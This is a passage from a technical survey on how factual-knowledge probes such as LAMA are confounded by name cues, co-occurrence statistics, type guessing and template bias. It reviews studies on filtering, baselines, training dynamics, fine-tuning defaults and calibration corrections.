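where F(x) is the Wikipedia2Vec vector for a word and E(x) is BERT's own vector for it. They fitted W on words that both systems share, then applied it to the vectors for pages. In "The native language of Jean Marais is", one vector for the Marais page replaces the pieces "Jean", "Mara" and "is". The rest of the sentence stays the same, and so do all of BERT's parameters.

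The two versions therefore share the same questions, templates and network, but only one receives the subject's name as text. If the deleted facts had been easier in general, both scores would have fallen by similar amounts. The version with names lost 9.0 points and the version with vectors lost 0.9, so most of the deleted facts were easy mainly for a model given the names.

The contrast is much clearer for the string filter than for the name filter. In the seven relations that the name filter affects, BERT lost 13.2 points on average, but the vector version also lost 5.9. Some of the deleted facts about people must have been easier for both models. Part of the vector version's loss may come from names, because it uses the ordinary name when a subject has no vector. In the first version of the paper, this happened for 46% of the subjects in Google-RE.

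It is possible to work out how each version did on the deleted facts from the scores and fact counts that Poerner and colleagues give for each relation:

| Relation | Facts | Number | With names | With entity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | deleted by the string filter | 791 | 99% | 41% |
| Manufacturer | kept | 191 | 31% | 43% |
| Native language | deleted by the name filter | 560 | 92% | 89% |
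| Native language | kept | 415 | 46% | 82% |

On questions about native languages, the two versions do about equally well when the subject's name suggests the right answer. When it doesn't, the version that uses names gets only half as many right, while the version that uses vectors does almost as well as before.

Another of their experiments shows that including the name can lower accuracy. They gave BERT both the vector and the name, separated by a slash. On the 415 native-language facts with unhelpful names, accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 81.9% for the vector alone. BERT had the vector in both cases, so the name must have led it to some wrong answers.

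None of this shows how many facts the original BERT had stored. The vectors contain information from Wikipedia that BERT may never have learned, and they reflect which words tend to appear near mentions of a person. If "French" often appears near "Jean Marais", the vector may lead BERT to predict "French" without representing the fact that French is his native language.

### What the filters get wrong

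Like other filters, the name filter also deletes facts that the model knows. BERT got 92% of the deleted native-language facts right, and 46% of the remaining ones. If it knew 46% of the deleted facts too, then about half of its correct answers on them came from knowledge. This estimate is rough because misleading names and a general preference for "French" also affect the 46%.

The filter deletes facts based on BERT-base's name associations, so it may lower BERT-base's score more than other models' scores. On the same native-language facts, BERT-large's score fell from 78.2% to 58.6%, a smaller drop than BERT-base's. KnowBert, a version of BERT trained to use entity vectors together with the text, fell only from 73.3% to 72.2%. A model that reads names can therefore still do well when they are unhelpful, if it has better information about the subject.

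The top-three rule is loose for cities. The filter deleted the fact that Christel Bodenstein was born in Munich because BERT ranked Munich third for both "Christel" and "Bodenstein". Her name suggests that she is German, but it is little help in telling whether she was born in Munich, Berlin or Hamburg.

The filters also miss many cues. The name filter covers only people, so places, companies and organisations go through the string filter alone. The string filter catches the Australian Senate, because "Australian" contains "Australia", but would miss a Danish institution, because "Danish" does not contain "Denmark". Neither filter deleted any of the 225 facts about which body an organisation belongs to. BERT scores 67.1% on these facts, not far above the Naive Bayes classifier that sees only the words in the names.

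Averaging over relations can also hide an effect. The name filter removed more than half of the nationality facts, but BERT already scored 0.0% on nationality because of the relation's template. Removing those facts could not lower the score, no matter how much BERT relies on names when given a better template.

Poerner and colleagues delete "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat" as easy to guess, but "guess" is the wrong word when the question contains the answer. BERT was right on 99% of the deleted manufacturer facts, so copying the brand from the name is about as reliable as looking it up, and just as useful to someone who wants to know who makes the car.

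Deleting the fact still makes sense in a test of memory. BERT would probably also answer "Fiat" for a made-up Fiat model, so its correct answer for the Multipla does not show that it has stored anything about that car. Poerner and colleagues accept that reasoning from names is a useful ability, and object only to counting it as factual knowledge. A benchmark could report separate scores for facts whose answer is in the name and for the rest.

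### What else does a subject-only input measure?

A subject-only score reflects more than what a model can infer from the spelling of a name. Given the full name, the model can also use anything it associates with that person, including words that often appear in the same texts. Poerner and colleagues make it harder for BERT to recognise the actor Jean Marais by asking about "Jean" and "Marais" separately, but a rare surname may still identify one person.

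Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how far such associations could go without any language model. They used the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection on which the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models were trained. For each subject in LAMA's T-REx facts, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and each possible answer, and chose the answer with the highest count. This is the same as choosing the object o that maximises

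P(o | s) = (documents containing both s and o) / (documents containing s).

The count ignores the relation, which affects the result only because Kang and Choi limited the candidates to the objects of that relation. For "Dante was born in", the method picks the city that appears with Dante in the most documents.

It was right for about 60% of the facts, as often as GPT-J. A method can therefore answer most of LAMA from just the subject and a list of candidates of the right type, even if it cannot distinguish where someone was born from where they died. The 60% figure counts every fact equally, so it is not directly comparable with LAMA scores that average over relations.

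Equal scores do not mean that GPT-J works the same way. Kang and Choi looked for evidence in its errors, such as these:

| Prompt | Correct answer (documents shared with the subject) | GPT-J's answer (documents shared with the subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

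In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. A preference for the answer that appears more often with the subject therefore cannot by itself explain the other 62%.

The share reached 95% for facts whose correct answer appears in only about 1% of the documents that mention the subject. Kang and Choi conclude that the bias is worst for rare facts. That may be true, but this figure is weak evidence for it. If the right answer has one of the lowest counts on the list, almost any wrong answer will have a higher count, even if the model picks at random.

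They also found that GPT-J and the smaller models were more accurate when the subject and the correct answer appeared together more often in the training text. The pattern remained after they trained the models further on LAMA facts. It also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although for these models they had to use the Pile as a stand-in for the real training text.

This correlation may mean that a model has learned only that two words go together. But a text that states a fact normally mentions both its subject and its object, so a model that learned facts from text would also do better on pairs it had seen often. The rise in BEAR scores with the number of matching sentences is ambiguous in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to keep the subject fixed and change the relation, as Contrastive Knowledge Assessment does. A model that relies only on association will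 give the same city for where Dante was born and where he died.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, approached the question by hiding words. They took Wikipedia sentences that state a known fact, hid the object, and had BERT and its relatives fill it in. They then hid some of the remaining words as well and measured how much worse the model did:

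effect = average of (1/rank with the words visible − 1/rank with the words hidden),

where rank is the position of the correct answer among the model's predictions, and any answer below the top 100 counts as zero. If the right answer falls from first place to second, the effect is 0.5.

| Words hidden | Effect on BERT-large |
|---|---|
| The words nearest the blank | 0.411 |
| The words that most often occur with the answer | 0.179 |
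| The words for the subject and relation | 0.160 |
| Random words | 0.100 |

Hiding the subject and relation hurt the models' predictions less than hiding words that often occur with the answer, and only somewhat more than hiding random words. Li and colleagues conclude that the models capture facts ineffectively because they depend on the wrong words. However, a Wikipedia sentence usually contains several clues. In their example about Columbus's death, hiding "Columbus" and "died" still leaves information about when he was born and the words "was an Italian explorer". BERT may use his name when it is visible but still be able to predict the answer from the other clues when it is hidden.

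They also found that when a model depended more on the subject and relation for a fact, it tended to answer separate prompts about that fact more accurately and consistently. Depending on words that often occur with the answer had little or no such benefit. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models have difficulty learning new facts from a few texts because they are biased towards learning which words occur together instead of the factual association.

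### How much do newer models get from a name?

Models have become much better at inferring nationality from names since BERT. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, only a person's name and asked it to choose among 99 nationalities. This is a subject-only test in which the only fact to look up is the nationality itself. The model was right for 75.9% of about 7,500 names. The best conventional classifier, trained on 60,000 labelled names to link letter patterns to nationalities, was right for 48.1%.

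GPT-4.1-mini still makes the mistake that BERT made with Ceccaldi. It labeled Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian, as French and Santokh Singh Matharu, who is Kenyan, as Indian. Of its 1,831 wrong answers in one run, 788 were in the right part of the world, such as "British" for someone listed as Welsh.

Inoshita attributes the model's lead over the classifier to world knowledge. This could be better knowledge of names in general, such as the Slavic ending "-ovich", or knowledge of the specific people. The test cannot separate the two, because the names belong to real people, some of whom may appear in the model's training data.

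A follow-up, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), suggests that the people a model recalls can contribute to its nationality predictions. The study used two prompts, one for public figures in general and one for sport and entertainment, to have a model list up to four real people with the same name or a very similar one. The most common nationality among them became the answer, and the model predicted nationality directly only if it could not name anyone. Accuracy rose to 81.7%. The method permits exact matches, so the list may include the person in question.

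A name-only baseline is harder to use with a model that has learned about many people. If GPT-4.1-mini answers "French" when given only "Jean Marais", a filter would delete the fact as guessable, even if the model gave that answer because it had learned about the actor. The more people a model's training data covers, the more real knowledge such a filter is likely to remove.

### The same subject under another name

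Replacing the subject with another person changes both the person and the name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) change only the name. Their dataset, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. For each fact, one question uses the article's title and at least one other uses the title of a redirect page, but the correct answer is the same.

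The dataset has 14,672 facts from 16 relations and 15,888 alternative names. The researchers sorted these names into three groups, with some overlap:

- 8,667 are different names or abbreviations, such as birth names, pseudonyms and initials.
- 4,928 are spelling variants, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops.
- 2,884 are common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo".

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose size is not public, and 12 other models with between 410 million and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt began with 15 worked examples, one from each of the other relations, and the researchers repeated the test with reworded questions. They checked whether each model was right under both names, wrong under both, or right under only one.

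Every model sometimes answered correctly for only one of a subject's names. Spelling variants changed the outcome least and different names changed it most, with common errors usually in between. Initials were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family.

The clearest numbers come from a pilot study that tested Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, on a similar set of questions. In 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, Pythia was right under only one of the subject's two names. It was right under the usual name in about 7,100 pairs, but in about 40% of those it was wrong under the less usual name. In 608 pairs it was right only under the less usual name.

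Some of the examples in the paper show how differently these changes can arise:

| Question | Usual name | Other name | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: "DJ" | Jack Back: "actor" | DJ |
| Sport | José García Castro: "baseball" | Pepillo II: "soccer" | soccer |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski: "baseball player" | Stan Covaleski: "actor" | baseball player |

The spelling of "David Guetta" doesn't suggest a DJ, so Pythia had probably stored the fact that he is one and failed to connect it with his pseudonym. Its answer of "baseball" for José García Castro looks more like a guess, perhaps based on a Spanish name that many baseball players could have.

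A changed answer is therefore hard to interpret. The new name may have removed a cue the model was using, or the model may have stored the fact without linking it to that name. RedirectQA has no subject-only baseline that could distinguish these explanations. A correct answer under both names is more informative, particularly if one is a pseudonym unconnected to the answer, because a model guessing from spelling would have to guess correctly from two different spellings.

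Nishida and colleagues also tested whether models store facts separately under each name. For the models with public training text, they counted how often the text mentions each subject under any name, and how often it uses the particular name in the question. They then correlated each count with accuracy while holding the other constant. The results for Pythia-12B were:

| Names in the questions | Mentions under any name | Mentions of this particular name |
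|---|---|---|
| Usual names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative names | 0.146 | 0.064 |

For usual names, accuracy depends on how often the training text mentions the subject under any of its names, and the frequency of the particular name adds nothing. This suggests that what a model learns about someone under one name is partly available under another. It also fits recall from memory, since more mentions of a person should not improve a guess based on spelling. But the correlations are weak. Even without controlling for the frequency of the particular name, the subject's total mentions account for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy under usual names, so name cues could still have a large effect.

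Pythia-12B was much worse when asked directly whether two names belong to the same subject, as in "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It output "yes" for only a third of the true pairs. With true and false pairs weighted equally, its accuracy was 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

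## What does a model answer when it does not know the subject?

A language model gives an answer even for a person who never appeared in its training text. A model that has learned nothing about Dante can still predict from the prompt "Dante was born in" that a city may come next. If it names one of ten equally common cities at random, it will be right one time in ten. This is type guessing, and it raises a model's score without any knowledge of the subject.

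In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested how models complete sentences about subjects they cannot know. They replaced the real subjects in eight of LAMA's relations with invented names of similar background, such as other Australian-sounding names for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They then searched for a sample of the names in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models they tested. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name at most twice. A safe completion was always possible, such as "a region in his country" instead of "Victoria", but the models strongly favoured specific answers for invented subjects as well as real ones.

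### Separating the type from the answer

Cao and colleagues measured type guessing by putting ten worked examples before each LAMA question to show BERT-large what sort of answer to give. For instance, "Obama was born in Hawaii" might precede "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]". They picked the examples at random but excluded any that contained the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%, as 11.81% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 5.94% from right to wrong.

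To find out whether the gain came from better types, they needed to know the right type for each relation. Their algorithm finds it in Wikidata:

1. Collect all the correct answers to the relation in LAMA, such as Chicago and other birthplaces.
2. Look up what each answer is an instance of, and which broader types include that one. Chicago is a big city, and big cities are a subclass of cities.
3. Sort these types from the most specific to the most general, and take the first that covers more than 80% of the answers.

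For birthplaces, the result is "city". Without worked examples, 68% of BERT-large's answers across all relations were of the right type, compared with 51% of RoBERTa-large's.

Cao and colleagues then calculated the in-type rank, the correct answer's position among candidates of the right type. Suppose a model's most likely completions for Dante are, in order, "1265", "Italy", "Rome", "May" and "Florence". Florence ranks fifth overall but second among the cities. If worked examples move both cities to the top without changing their order, Florence rises to second overall, but its in-type rank is still second.

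This is roughly what happened with BERT-large. The in-type rank of the correct answer improved for 33.05% of the questions, stayed the same for 35.47% and got worse for 31.47%. The mean reciprocal rank within the type, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, rose only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.494.

The results for individual relations show how little the right type can be worth:

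| Relation | Type | Change in answers of the right type (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | business | +99.2 | +12.0 |
| Citizenship | sovereign state | +84.2 | +43.4 |
| Work location | city | +70.6 | +26.1 |
| Continent | continent | +51.2 | +10.9 |
| Place of death | city | +16.4 | +1.3 |
| Place of birth | city | +4.3 | −6.3 |

With the examples, BERT-large went from almost never naming a business as the employer to almost always naming one, but its accuracy rose by only 12 points. For birthplaces, the examples hardly changed the type of answer, and accuracy fell. Whenever BERT-large got a birthplace right without the examples and wrong with them, its wrong answer was still a city.

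The whole average gain comes from nine of the 41 relations, which gained more than ten points each. The other 32 lost slightly on balance. The largest gain, 68 points, was for the "named after" relation, which alone accounts for more than a quarter of the average gain. Type is a weak explanation for this gain, because the algorithm's type for the relation is "physical object", which rules out very little. Cao and colleagues noticed that in a few relations the examples also show that the answer is often part of the subject's name. That could explain this gain, since Poerner and colleagues' string filter removed 75% of the relation's facts.

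The types vary in quality. The type for native languages is "Indo-European languages", so a correct answer of "Finnish" would count as the wrong type. The 80% rule allows up to a fifth of a relation's correct answers to fall outside its type.

BERT-large ranks answers of the right type better than chance. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.49, whereas ranking 100 candidates at random would give about 0.05. The model was already using something to rank the cities, whether stored facts, the subject's name or a preference for common answers. The worked examples did not improve the ranking, which is unsurprising because a sentence about Obama contains no information about where Jobs was born. But the experiment shows that a method can add six points to a LAMA score without making the model better at telling one city from another.

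### What typed scoring can hide

Typed scoring offers the model only candidates of the right kind, so it removes this sort of gain. But two methods with similar typed scores can still differ widely in how they choose among the candidates. Dufter and colleagues counted how many different answers each method gave. The relations had 151 possible answers on average, of which BERT-base used 85 and fastText, which is given only the subject, used 119. Within a relation, one object tended to dominate BERT's answers, often the most common correct answer. A typed score gives full credit whenever that object is correct.

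Clues in names also help both BERT and fastText. BERT's typed score fell from 39.6% on LAMA to 30.7% on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, and fastText's fell from 41.2% to 33.4%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.7%, so BERT was only seven points better than a method that ignores the subject.

Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer much as fastText does, by picking the candidate most similar to the subject, but their results give some reasons to doubt this. fastText needed a vocabulary of a million tokens to reach 41.2%, and scored only 26.9% with BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. BERT can combine the pieces of a long name, whereas fastText just averages them. BERT can also often find the right type of answer from the template, but typed scoring hides this, its main advantage over fastText.

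### Where the default answer comes from

If a model knows that the answer is a city but not which one, its default probably reflects patterns in its training text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effects of three such patterns:

- how often an object appears with the template, whoever the subject is
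- how often it appears in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the relation
- whether the complete sentence, with both subject and object, appears in the text.

The ideal experiment would change these counts in the training text and retrain the model, but that is expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead compared closely matched cases in BERT's training text, which was English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For "Daria debuted on", for example, they compared MTV, the network that appears most often with this template, with the BBC, the next most frequent. They then checked how much more often models predict the most frequent object than the next most frequent one.

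The two objects may differ in other ways that affect the prediction, so the comparison has to adjust for these:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ over z of P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

X is 1 for the object that appears most often with the template and 0 for the second most frequent, and Y is 1 if the model predicts that object. Z is what else must be held constant, in this case whether the complete sentence appears in the training text. The notation do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The effect is P(Y | do(X = 1)) − P(Y | do(X = 0)).

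They estimated the effect of the subject in the same way, but also included templates with a changed relation, much as Contrastive Knowledge Assessment does. For example, they replaced "[X] worked for [Y]" with "[X] acquired [Y]".

The table gives the effects in percentage points. RoBERTa's original training text is not public, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new version on BERT's text.

| Model | Template and object | Subject and object | Complete sentence |
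|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.42 | 18.54 | 2.95 |
| BERT-large | 9.27 | 19.81 | 4.14 |
| Average of 25 other BERT-base models | 9.12 | 17.83 | 3.73 |
| RoBERTa-base, newly trained | 16.62 | 5.83 | 5.39 |

A program that always gave the correct answer would score 0, 0.23 and 1.62 on these measures, so correct recall cannot explain the larger effects. The effects for models with random parameters were mostly close to zero.

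The template effect varies widely between relations, which the averages don't show. For the 25 BERT-base models, it was 50.34 points for membership of an organisation and 0.02 for citizenship. For "capital of", it was 0.41, while the subject effect was 57.64. BERT's default answer for an unknown subject therefore probably depends heavily on the template for some relations and hardly at all for others.

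Training text alone does not determine these effects. RoBERTa-base was trained on the same text as BERT but relied more on the template and less on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suspect this is because BERT also learns to judge whether one passage follows another, a task RoBERTa's training omits.

Elazar and colleagues' adjustment for the template effect does not account for how common each object is in the text as a whole, so part of that effect could be a general preference for common words. They acknowledge that factors missing from their analysis could bias the estimates.

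### Models learn the default before the facts

Elazar and colleagues also tracked their RoBERTa model through 83 passes over its training text. The effect of subject and object appearing together levelled off after about 20 passes. The effect of complete sentences stayed near zero for the first 30 passes, then rose slowly. This suggests the model learns broad associations first and memorizes particular statements later, but with real text it is hard to tell when a model has learned a given fact.

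Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, made this question easier to study by training models on biographies of invented people. The standard version had 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. For each person, the researchers used 20 of each attribute's 25 templates in training and kept five for testing, so a model could not pass by repeating a sentence it had seen. The main model was left-to-right and had 44 million parameters.

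Because they had generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how well a model would do if it knew only how common each answer was. Its average loss, which is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, would be

H(r) = −Σ over objects o of P(o | r) × log P(o | r).

There were 800 possible birthplaces. If they are equally common, a model that does not know the subject can do no better than give each one a probability of 1/800, which is a loss of log 800, or about 6.7. A perfect template-only baseline would have this loss. A lower loss on the full prompts shows that the model has learned something about individual people.

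Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned the overall distribution of answers and its loss fell to the level given by the formula. In the second, the loss stayed at that level for a long time, with accuracy near zero. In the third, the model began to connect particular people with their attributes.

The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. One reason may be that a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the birthplace goes with the name. Zucchet and colleagues also found that when the model predicted an attribute, its attention to the name was weak at first and grew during the plateau. When they trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more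 often than others, as they do in real text.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) gave a mathematical account of the same order of learning in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They proved that a much simplified model with a single attention head passes through a stage where it outputs P(o | r), the distribution of answers given the relation alone. They call this a "hallucination" stage because the model answers plausibly without using the subject.

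The fully trained model did not return to this distribution when Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the training text. Soon after the plateau, its loss on these people rose above the level it would have had by giving every answer its usual probability. The model had become confident in its answers about them, and it was usually wrong. For example, if it put half its probability on one wrong city and spread the rest evenly over the other 799, its loss would be about 7.4 instead of 6.7. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had learned about.

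So the overall distribution describes the model's answers for everyone during the plateau, but not its answer for a particular person it doesn't know afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues do not determine which known people influence that answer. People with similar names are an obvious possibility.

In models trained on real text, the default answer should matter most for obscure facts. *LMEnt* (2025) compared models of different sizes whose training text had been searched for mentions of each subject and answer. Larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer occurred together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts. Not all wrong answers are defaults. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that one group of LLaMA-3-8B's errors mainly concerned popular subjects, and that the model's internal representations of these subjects were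 about as strong as when it answered correctly. Here the model may be giving something it associates with the subject instead of a generic answer.

### Fine-tuning can change the default

Most models that people use have also gone through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of questions and suitable responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the model's default comes from those fine-tuning examples it cannot answer from what it already knows. Since the question does not help the model predict the response, it can best reduce its loss by learning which responses such questions usually have:

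P_default = argmin over P of Σ over unfamiliar examples i of L(P, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the response in example i and L is the loss. With the usual log loss, the solution is the proportion of unfamiliar examples that have each response. The same distribution applies to every unfamiliar question, which is why Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess".

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a dataset of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. In the first version, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, only the familiar questions had this even spread, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both resulting models favoured the correct option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over all four letters,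 and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

The default answer can also be a refusal. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples "I don't know", and the model gave this response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on whether it was likely to know the answer.

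Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, had a similar effect. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. With four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when that lost no points.

These experiments concern letters and refusals more than the cities and languages used in factual probes. But they show that a template-only baseline has to come from the same version of a model as the full-prompt score, because fine-tuning can change the model's default answer even if it adds no facts.

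A model may also fall back on its default for subjects it does know. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that fine-tuning on little-known facts can teach this habit. They analysed a simplified model with one attention layer, in which the score of an answer o is

score(o) = a × m(s, o) + (1 − a) × m(r, o).

Here m(s, o) is how strongly the model associates the answer with the subject, m(r, o) is how strongly it associates the answer with the wording of the question, and a is the share of attention on the subject. Suppose a question asks for the occupation of a painter. The subject contributes 4 to "painter" and 0 to "actor", while the question contributes 3 to "actor" and 0 to "painter". With a at 0.5, "painter" scores higher, by 2 to 1.5. With a at 0.4, "actor" scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.6, although the model has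 stored the same fact. If the painter were more famous and the subject contributed 8, "painter" would still score higher at 0.4, by 3.2 to 1.8.

Each fine-tuning example shifts attention towards whichever part of the input better predicts the answer. For an obscure subject, m(s, o) is small, so that part is often the wording of the question. Other questions about occupations share this wording, so the model then attends less to the subject in all of them.

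To test this in Llama 7B, Ghosal and colleagues used questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only the questions with the most common answer in each group ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), split them into a more popular and a less popular half, and trained one model on each. One model learned that Vanessa Angel is an actor, and the other that the much more obscure Edwin Wallock is. Both halves had the same relations and answers. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to repeat "actor" would get them wrong.

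| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Less popular subjects | 37.4% |
| More popular subjects | 44.5% |

Even the obscure examples helped, presumably because they taught the model the question format. But they helped seven points less than the popular ones, and the model fine-tuned on them also attended less to the subject's name. It did about as well as the other model on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but worse when the test included less popular ones. This fits the formula, in which weakly stored facts are the easiest to override.

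The effect also appeared in ordinary fine-tuning data. On history questions from MMLU, Mistral-7B scored 68.7% after fine-tuning on the half of the data it knew best, 59.4% after fine-tuning on the other half, and 67.4% after fine-tuning on all of it. The halves can differ in more than familiarity, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the explanation.

### The template-only baseline as an answer for a stranger

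If a model has learned nothing about a subject and the name gives no clue, then P(o | s, r) = P(o | r), and the full prompt should produce the same probabilities as the template alone. The main reason to run a template-only baseline is therefore to approximate what the model would answer for an unfamiliar subject, and so how much of its score it could get without having learned anything about the subjects.

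A placeholder such as "N/A" is the poorest substitute for an unknown subject when the subject's name is informative. A model may answer "Sydney" for an invented cyclist with an Australian-sounding name but "London" for "N/A". It is therefore useful to test invented names as well as placeholders, and averaging over many invented names also keeps facts about real people out of the baseline. But if the invented names all come from the same background as the real subject, the baseline will include name cues as well as prompt bias.

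Ghosal and colleagues' results also affect how to interpret a model giving the same answer with and without a subject. If a model answers "actor" both for a painter and when no one is named, it may have no stored fact about the painter, or it may have one that the question's wording overrides. A template-only baseline cannot distinguish these cases, and the model might answer correctly if the researcher worded the question differently.

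Overconfidence causes the opposite error, in which a guess looks like recall. Suppose a model is asked for each stranger's city, and there are ten equally common cities. For each stranger, it gives one city a probability of 0.9, choosing each city equally often. Averaged over many strangers, every city has a probability of 0.1. For the one stranger in ten whose city the model guesses correctly, the full prompt gives the correct answer nine times its baseline probability, and a ratio score could count this as knowledge. A researcher can check for this by comparing the model's confidence for real subjects with its confidence for individual invented ones, before averaging. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the model was more confident about people it had learned about, so the comparison can be somewhat informative, but a confident answer alone does not show that the model knows the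 person.

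## Does correcting for the template's bias recover more facts?

If a question's wording can override a fact that a model has stored, reducing the wording's influence might recover the fact. Calibration corrections attempt this by dividing each answer's probability by an estimate of its answer prior and choosing the answer with the highest ratio. They leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they can change which candidate answer ranks first but cannot add facts to the model.

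Suppose BERT has to complete "Albanians is affiliated with the ___ religion" (the template causes the bad grammar) and gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Full prompt | Template-only input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Muslim | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

The full prompt alone gives "Christian". But naming the Albanians makes "Christian" less likely than it was without a subject and "Muslim" six times as likely, so the corrected answer is "Muslim". The numbers in this example are invented, except for the probability of about 0.90 that BERT-base gives "Christian" when the subject is missing. When Xu and colleagues applied a correction to BERT-base, its answer for the Albanians did change from "Christian" to "Muslim". The correction also fixed its answers about iChat and Vladislav Tretiak.

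KaRR uses the same ratio, but only to score an answer the researcher already knows is correct. Bias correction uses the ratio to choose the answer, so it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one if the estimated prior is inaccurate.

### Ways to estimate the prior

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced contextual calibration for GPT-3, a family of left-to-right models from 2020. They adjust the list of answer probabilities p with

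q = softmax(W p + b), where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0.

Here p_cf is the same list for a content-free input. The matrix W divides each answer's probability by its content-free probability, so all answers score equally when the input has no content. In one sentiment task, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A", and the correction brings this to an even split.

Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three inputs, which are "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. For LAMA they also tried replacing only the subject, as in "N/A was born in", which is a template-only input. They kept the relations whose blank comes at the end of the template, and let the model choose from its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. These are the accuracies for two sizes of GPT-3:

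| Worked examples in the prompt | 2.7 billion parameters, before | After | 175 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 30.1% |
| 1 | 29.7% | 31.6% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 35.8% | 37.4% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 63.8% | 63.6% |

The correction adds seven to nine points without worked examples and almost nothing once the prompt has a few. It probably helps by favoring the right type of answer. Without examples, "Khalid Karami was born in" can continue with a year or with "the", and so can "N/A was born in". Dividing by the template-only probabilities makes these continuations rank lower and places rank higher. A single worked example, such as "Alexander Berntsson was born in Sweden", favors places more effectively, raising the smaller model from 14.0% to 29.7% without the correction.

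Worked examples also introduce bias. With four of them, the smaller model repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although this was right only 24.7% of the time. Contextual calibration should counteract this bias, but it gained only 1.6 points here. The paper's LAMA figures for GPT-2 cannot confirm these results, because they are identical to those for the smaller GPT-3, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

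Division can also favor very unlikely tokens when the list of possible answers is long. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a ratio of 100, far above the 6 for "Muslim". Zhao and colleagues report that subtracting the content-free probabilities gave higher accuracy than dividing by them on tasks with the full vocabulary. They nevertheless concluded that factual probes may underestimate what models can answer, and recommended the correction for future probes.

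Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had a different reason to divide. A model spreads its probability over all the ways of writing the same answer, so an unusual wording loses to a common one. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but it prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A.". Their score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of

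P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain premise),

where the domain premise is a short string that signals what sort of answer is due. For "The bar closed because" it is the word "because". For "Dante was born in" it could be "was born in".

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(question | answer) / P(question). P(question) is the same for every answer, so the method chooses the answer that gives the question the highest probability. For the Albanians, this is the religion whose followers are most likely to be Albanian, regardless of how many followers it has.

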